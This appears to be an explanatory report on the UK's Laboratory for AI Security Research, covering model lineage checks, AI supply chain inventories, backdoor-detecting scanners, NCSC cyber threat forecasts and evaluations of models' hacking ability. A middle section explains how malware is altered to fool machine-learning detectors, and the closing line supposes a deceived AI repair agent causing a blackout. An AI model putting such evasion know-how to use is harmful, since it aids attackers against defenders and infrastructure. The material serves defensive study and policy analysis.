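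LASR wanted a method to establish "with certainty" that one model was derived from another. Suppose a company takes model A, trains it further on data D and releases model B. It could sign a record containing H(A), H(D) and H(B), and the next company in the chain could add its own. Investigators could then trace a fault back through the records. But the signature only proves that the company signed the record. To check that the record is true, somebody would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and may not give exactly the same weights.

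Comparing the weights of two models takes fewer resources. In April 2026, Cisco released an open-source toolkit for checking a model's lineage. The file that describes a model's architecture can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Close similarity between weights is good evidence of a common origin, but it doesn't provide the certainty LASR asked for. Confirming a model's lineage also wouldn't show that the original model was safe.

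The final part of the call concerns models already in service, whose behaviour can drift by accident or through tampering. LASR suggested monitoring for unusual outputs and testing whether a model fails safely in a power grid or a water treatment plant. Such tests are close to what the Turing had asked about, detecting tampering from a model's behaviour, but operators have an advantage over the Turing's theorists. They know what a pump controller should do and can test for that without knowing what an attacker might have hidden.

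Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names three companies selected for the programme. Mind Foundry, an Oxford spin-out, turns sensor data into information for defence and security users. Secure Agentics monitors AI agents and intervenes when they misbehave. Tikos Technologies looks for vulnerabilities in models by examining their internal activity. Plexal did not say what each company would build on the programme. Symvan Capital's *TIKOS® selected for UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research* says Tikos would work on model integrity by checking behaviour continuously and enforcing security rules while agents run. This account describes planned work, and Symvan is not an independent source because it is an investor in Tikos.

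### Inventories and the white paper

LASR left standards for AI bills of materials out of the supply chain call, saying they were already well supported and did not need its help. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and the AI version adds models and data. The American cyber security agency CISA said in 2023 that such lists should cover AI models, and the G7's cyber security agencies have since backed the idea, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recounts.

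In April 2026, Cisco made a stronger criticism in *AI Supply Chain Security: From Visibility to Action*, a white paper written with Plexal and government partners through LASR. Dunne (2026) summarised the argument for Cisco in *Securing the Future*. Inventories and model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose and limits, record a system at one moment. But developers update models often, and agents connect to outside tools as they work, so an assessment may be out of date before anyone finishes it. If a system has 30 components and each changes about once a month, an inventory will stay accurate for roughly a day.

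Software can produce a fresh inventory with every update, which answers part of this criticism. This works less well when a company rents a model over the internet, because the supplier can change the model without the customer noticing. The white paper's more serious criticism is its claim that current transparency methods "do not enable action". When researchers find a flaw in an ordinary software component, they publish it, and anyone with an inventory can check whether they are affected. In 2022, for example, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" that imitated part of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Once the news broke, a company with a good inventory could have searched it for that name. For models, there is often no published record to check. GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain* lists the lack of a global repository of AI vulnerabilities among the main challenges, and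 calls bills of materials necessary but not sufficient.

Dunne lists four dimensions of the problem:

- Data shapes how a model behaves, so a company that cannot trace its data cannot easily tell poor quality from deliberate poisoning.
- AI systems have many layers, from computing and storage to the software that runs the model, and older security tools do not monitor all of them.
- So many firms contribute to a system that none has a complete view, and it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.
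- Engineers can trace an ordinary software fault to a particular change in the code, but often cannot trace a compromised model to its source.

Researchers with no stated link to LASR drew up a similar list in the same month. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) identifies four structural gaps that existing supply chain protections do not address, including verifiability, versioning and observability. The overlap adds credibility to a diagnosis in which Cisco has a commercial interest. Dunne recommends continuous checking and the ability to block or isolate a faulty component, then invites readers to build those controls "with Cisco". The company already sells related products. Cisco's *Know Your AI Stack* presents an AI inventory tool that is available as free open-source software and also comes with a paid product, and in March 2026 Cisco (2026)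 announced tools for discovering agents and managing their access. This commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is likely to incline Cisco towards concluding that customers need more monitoring.

The argument is not LASR's official position either, as the white paper carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of LASR or the government. Plexal and GCSCC's March 2026 report has the same disclaimer. It supports inventories more strongly, recommending them as a defence against both poisoned data and malicious models, but it also recommends continuous monitoring, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis.

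### Published results

Plexal and GCSCC's report is the most substantial publication from this side of LASR and, unlike the papers on model security, credits LASR by name. It divides the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the AI core (data, algorithms and models), deployment, and the connections to users and other software. It also identifies "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear, such as rented models and data labelling by contractors. The report draws on a workshop with 17 people in September 2025 and a survey of 18. In the survey, 78 per cent (14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28 per cent (five people) reported changing suppliers over trust or compliance. Cisco and several security firms took part, so the figures are a poor guide to organisations in general. The case studies describe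 how attacks would proceed, but the researchers did not carry any out.

The companies' results are harder to find. LASR promised the supply chain group a "test harness" (a set-up for running a product under controlled conditions) and a final day of demonstrations to Cisco and LASR. It also suggested that companies simulate attacks with backdoored models and measure how well their products detect them. In their published accounts of Validate and the two Cisco-backed calls, LASR and Plexal give no such measurements and do not say whether anyone tried to defeat a product. Some tests may have taken place in private, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about weaknesses it had just found. LASR also brought some of its companies to CYBERUK 2026, but described the purpose as making contacts and raising awareness.

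A buyer would need to know at least what share of attacks a product catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If one in every thousand models is backdoored, a scan of 10,000 will catch nine of the ten backdoored models but also flag about 500 clean ones, so more than 98 per cent of the alarms will be false. A demonstration in which the scanner finds a planted backdoor would look equally impressive whether the false alarm rate was 5 per cent or almost zero.

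## Using AI for cyber defence and countering hostile states' use of it

LASR has published less about using AI for cyber defence or countering hostile states' use of AI than about protecting AI systems. The best example of defensive work is Queen's University Belfast's research on malware detectors. On hostile states, ministers offered one example and a declassified intelligence assessment.

### Malware detectors at Belfast

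Belfast's project to make malware detectors harder to fool began before LASR did. In the partners' statement that Plexal published, Paul Miller called the work crucial for securing the internet of things, which includes internet-connected cameras, meters and other devices. LASR may have funded some of the project later. McFadden said in May 2025 that LASR had funded research at Queen's, but did not say which projects.

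Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known malware, and a small change to a file can defeat it. A machine-learning detector learns general patterns from many files that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Software first turns each file into a list of features, such as whether the program can encrypt documents. The model combines the features of a file x into a score s(x) and flags the file if the score reaches a threshold t.

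Suppose a simple detector adds 3 points if a program encrypts files, 2 if it deletes backups and 1 if it contacts an unfamiliar server. It subtracts 1 point for each of three features common in legitimate software: a help menu, a licence notice and code for printing. The threshold is 4. A ransomware program with all the suspicious features and none of the legitimate ones scores 6, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds a help menu, a licence notice and some printing code that never runs, the score falls to 3 and the detector misses it, even though the program still encrypts the victim's files.

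With an adversarial image, the attacker usually keeps the change small so that nobody notices it. A malware writer can make large changes, because hardly anyone looks inside the file, but the program must still work. If A(x) is the set of files that behave in the same way as x, the attacker looks for a file x′ such that

x′ ∈ A(x) and s(x′) < t.

A(x) is very large because a computer runs only the instructions it reaches, while many detectors read the whole file. An attacker can append data that the program never uses, swap an instruction for an equivalent one, or encrypt the harmful code so that it is decrypted only when the program runs. A guarantee that covers only small changes is of little use here, since an attacker can append a megabyte of unused data.

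One defence is to stop the detector from subtracting points. Adding harmless material then cannot lower the score, and the altered ransomware still gets 6. But a legitimate backup program that encrypts files, deletes old backups and contacts a new server also gets 6, even if it has all three harmless features. The old detector would have given it 3 and let it through. The attacker can still hide the suspicious features by encrypting the code. Running the file in an isolated environment may expose them, unless the malware waits or detects that it is being observed. A cheap camera may also lack the computing power to run such a test.

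Researchers measure robustness by letting an attack program alter working malware under stated rules, checking that the altered files still do harm, and counting how many the detector catches. If the detector caught 950 of 1,000 files before the attack and 550 afterwards, its detection rate under attack is 55 per cent. A better attack might lower the rate further, so a fair test should let the attacker know how the defence works. The false alarm rate matters just as much, as it does for scanners that look for backdoored models.

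### North Korea and the declassified assessment

In the launch speech, McFadden gave one example of a hostile state using AI. He said that in 2023 the United States had for the first time publicly accused a state of using AI to aid malicious cyber activity. The state was North Korea, which had tried to use AI to speed up its malware development and scan for security gaps. This shows intent more than success, because he did not say whether the attempts worked or name any victims. In May 2025 he also mentioned that North Korea had stolen an estimated $1.34 billion in cryptocurrency the year before, but he did not connect the theft with AI.

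On that occasion McFadden announced that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, which showed that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber attacks. The same day, the NCSC published an assessment with almost the same wording, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It covers intrusion into computer systems and leaves out other threats such as influence operations. British intelligence analysts attach a range of probabilities to words like "likely", so readers can turn the main judgements into rough numbers:

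| NCSC judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of intrusion more effective, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and a large share that are more vulnerable | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| More states and other groups gain access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | 80–90% |
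| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Advanced attacks become fully automated from start to finish | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

These terms express likelihood. The NCSC did not separately rate its confidence in the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which judgements rest on secret intelligence and which on general reasoning. It warned that technical surprise was likely.

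The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods more than create new ones. It thought the most important development would be AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC also expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating rapid changes to malware to evade detection, the problem Belfast was working on. It thought only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models.

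McFadden's summary left out the assessment's judgement that Britain's growing use of AI, particularly in critical infrastructure, almost certainly gives attackers more to attack. The assessment therefore supports LASR's work on protecting models and agents, as well as the concern about hostile states.

### The official assessments of 2026

NCSC's central judgement has changed little since January 2024, when its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), also from NCSC, extends the projections to 2028. In a lecture at the defence think tank RUSI, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers in 2028 would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States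 Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

The NCSC's annual review in November went further, judging it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). It thought it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends, and named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure. Headlines made the forecast sound more certain than "highly likely", which leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it is wrong. The agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), described the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years, and ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will".

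Incident counts do not yet show a steady rise. McFadden said the NCSC received almost 2,000 reports of attacks in 2024, of which 90 were significant. *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026) put the next year's nationally significant incidents at over 200. But according to Constantin, there were 1,831 reports and only 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. These figures are a weak test of the forecast, because victims do not report every attack and the totals do not separate attacks that used AI. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and tricking people, which fits the NCSC's view that AI mainly improves familiar methods.

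The NCSC's judgement about automation looks like the weakest of those it made in 2025. In April 2026 Jarvis said that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had autonomously found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, or flaws with no fix yet. This did not prove the NCSC wrong, because finding flaws is only one stage of an attack. But the agency had expected AI to improve zero-day discovery for skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own, and a commercial developer's model was now finding zero-days in tests.

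### Why the Turing held back in the first year

The Alan Turing Institute had taken on safeguards against malicious use as part of its work for LASR, but it was more cautious about studying the attacks themselves. Its August 2024 research call, *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, recognised that AI agents might one day carry out attacks on their own. But it said technical research on this would not be the institute's main focus in the first year, because much of the work was "speculative and could be sensitive".

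Both reasons made sense for a university project of six months or less. In 2024 researchers had few autonomous attacks to study, so their results would have depended heavily on guesses about future models. Testing how well an AI agent can break into a network also requires building the agent, and a paper detailed enough for others to repeat the experiment could help attackers. GCHQ is a more natural place to build such an agent than the Turing, which was funding unclassified work by academics who did not need formal security clearance.

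Jarvis's remarks about Mythos less than two years later undermine the argument that the work was speculative. The argument about sensitivity has become stronger, because publishing a more capable attacking agent is more dangerous.

Meanwhile the Alan Turing Institute suggested preparing for a range of scenarios, using past cyber incidents, game theory and ideas from epidemiology. A simple model of an epidemic shows how this might help. Suppose attackers get from each hacked company into R others on average, and a share p of companies have fixed the flaw. Each hacked company then leads to R(1 − p) more, and the outbreak dies out if

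R(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/R.

If R is 2, more than half of companies need the fix, and if AI raises R to 4, more than three quarters do. Researchers can study this without building any malware, though the accuracy of the answer depends on their estimate of R.

### Can anyone trust tests of a model's hacking ability?

The call did ask for related research on evaluations of what models can do in cyber attacks. Developers and governments use these evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. The Alan Turing Institute wanted to know whether the results still hold after somebody modifies the model, for example by training it further or by training a smaller model to imitate it. This matters most for open-source models, because anyone can download one and train it on examples of hacking. It is hard to imagine a guarantee that covers every such change, because further training could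 teach the model a skill it lacked when testers examined it.

It also asked how much the tests cover. Testers mostly draw on what human experts do, but a model may be good at things that experts find difficult and would not think to try. Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a model is safe. If a way of getting round a model's safeguards works in 1 per cent of independent attempts, a team that tries 100 times has about a 37 per cent chance of never succeeding (0.99¹⁰⁰), while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. The Turing therefore wanted arguments for a model's safety that do not depend on testers with limited time and money having failed to break it.

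Another question was where to set thresholds. A "red line" is a capability that signals a significantly higher risk, and a "yellow line" gives warning before a model reaches it. For example, the red line might be completing a ten-step intrusion without help. If new safeguards take six months to build and models gain a step every three months, the warning has to come two steps early. Adding one step for measurement error and another in case testers failed to bring out the model's full ability puts the yellow line at six steps. If a developer sets it at nine, the safeguards may not be ready in time.

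The Turing also asked whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, and how quickly different industries adopt new defences. Which side gains more may depend more on the industry than on the AI model. If attackers exploit a flaw two days after its disclosure and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. AI that halves both times cuts this to 14 days. If the hospital cannot install the fix any faster because it has to test its medical equipment first, AI that halves only the attackers' time extends the exposure to 29 days.

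Much of the rest of the call's last heading covers safeguards: filtering users' prompts and models' answers, removing dangerous material from training data, monitoring accounts for abuse, and checking identities to keep banned users out. The Alan Turing Institute, which did not assume that progress would make models safer, cited findings that Google's more capable Gemini models resisted some automated attacks better than weaker ones but were less robust to attacks based on the meaning of the text.

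Most of these safeguards work only when an attacker depends on someone else's service, so a state that trains its own model does not have to pass an identity check. Going by the NCSC's 2025 account, safeguards should do more against criminals and less capable states, which adapt existing models, than against the few states able to exploit AI fully. Open-source models weaken the safeguards even against the less capable groups.

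### The 2026 appeal to AI companies

At CYBERUK on 22 April 2026, Jarvis asked the leading AI companies to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence" with the government. Jarvis envisaged a system that would find and deal with vulnerabilities in the most critical networks on its own, faster than any human team could. Jarvis said buying ready-made products would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure. The companies would contribute engineering talent and speed, and the government would contribute its classified intelligence. The plan is nicknamed the "national cyber shield", according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*.

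Neither Jarvis nor the accompanying UK Government press release mentioned LASR. The only AI research body that Jarvis credited was the AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos and was working directly with companies on the most advanced models. LASR may still contribute through partners such as the NCSC, but its calls had so far given small companies a few weeks to show that an idea was feasible, a much smaller task than building a national system with the largest AI developers.

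Jarvis promised a formal agenda "in due course". In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences and set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The £130 million for AI cyber defence followed later that month, and Stan quoted a minister as saying Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". That could favour the British companies LASR supports, although Jarvis had appealed largely to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American.

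The system would itself need securing, since an attacker who deceived an AI agent with permission to repair a power company's network could use that permission to cause a blackout.
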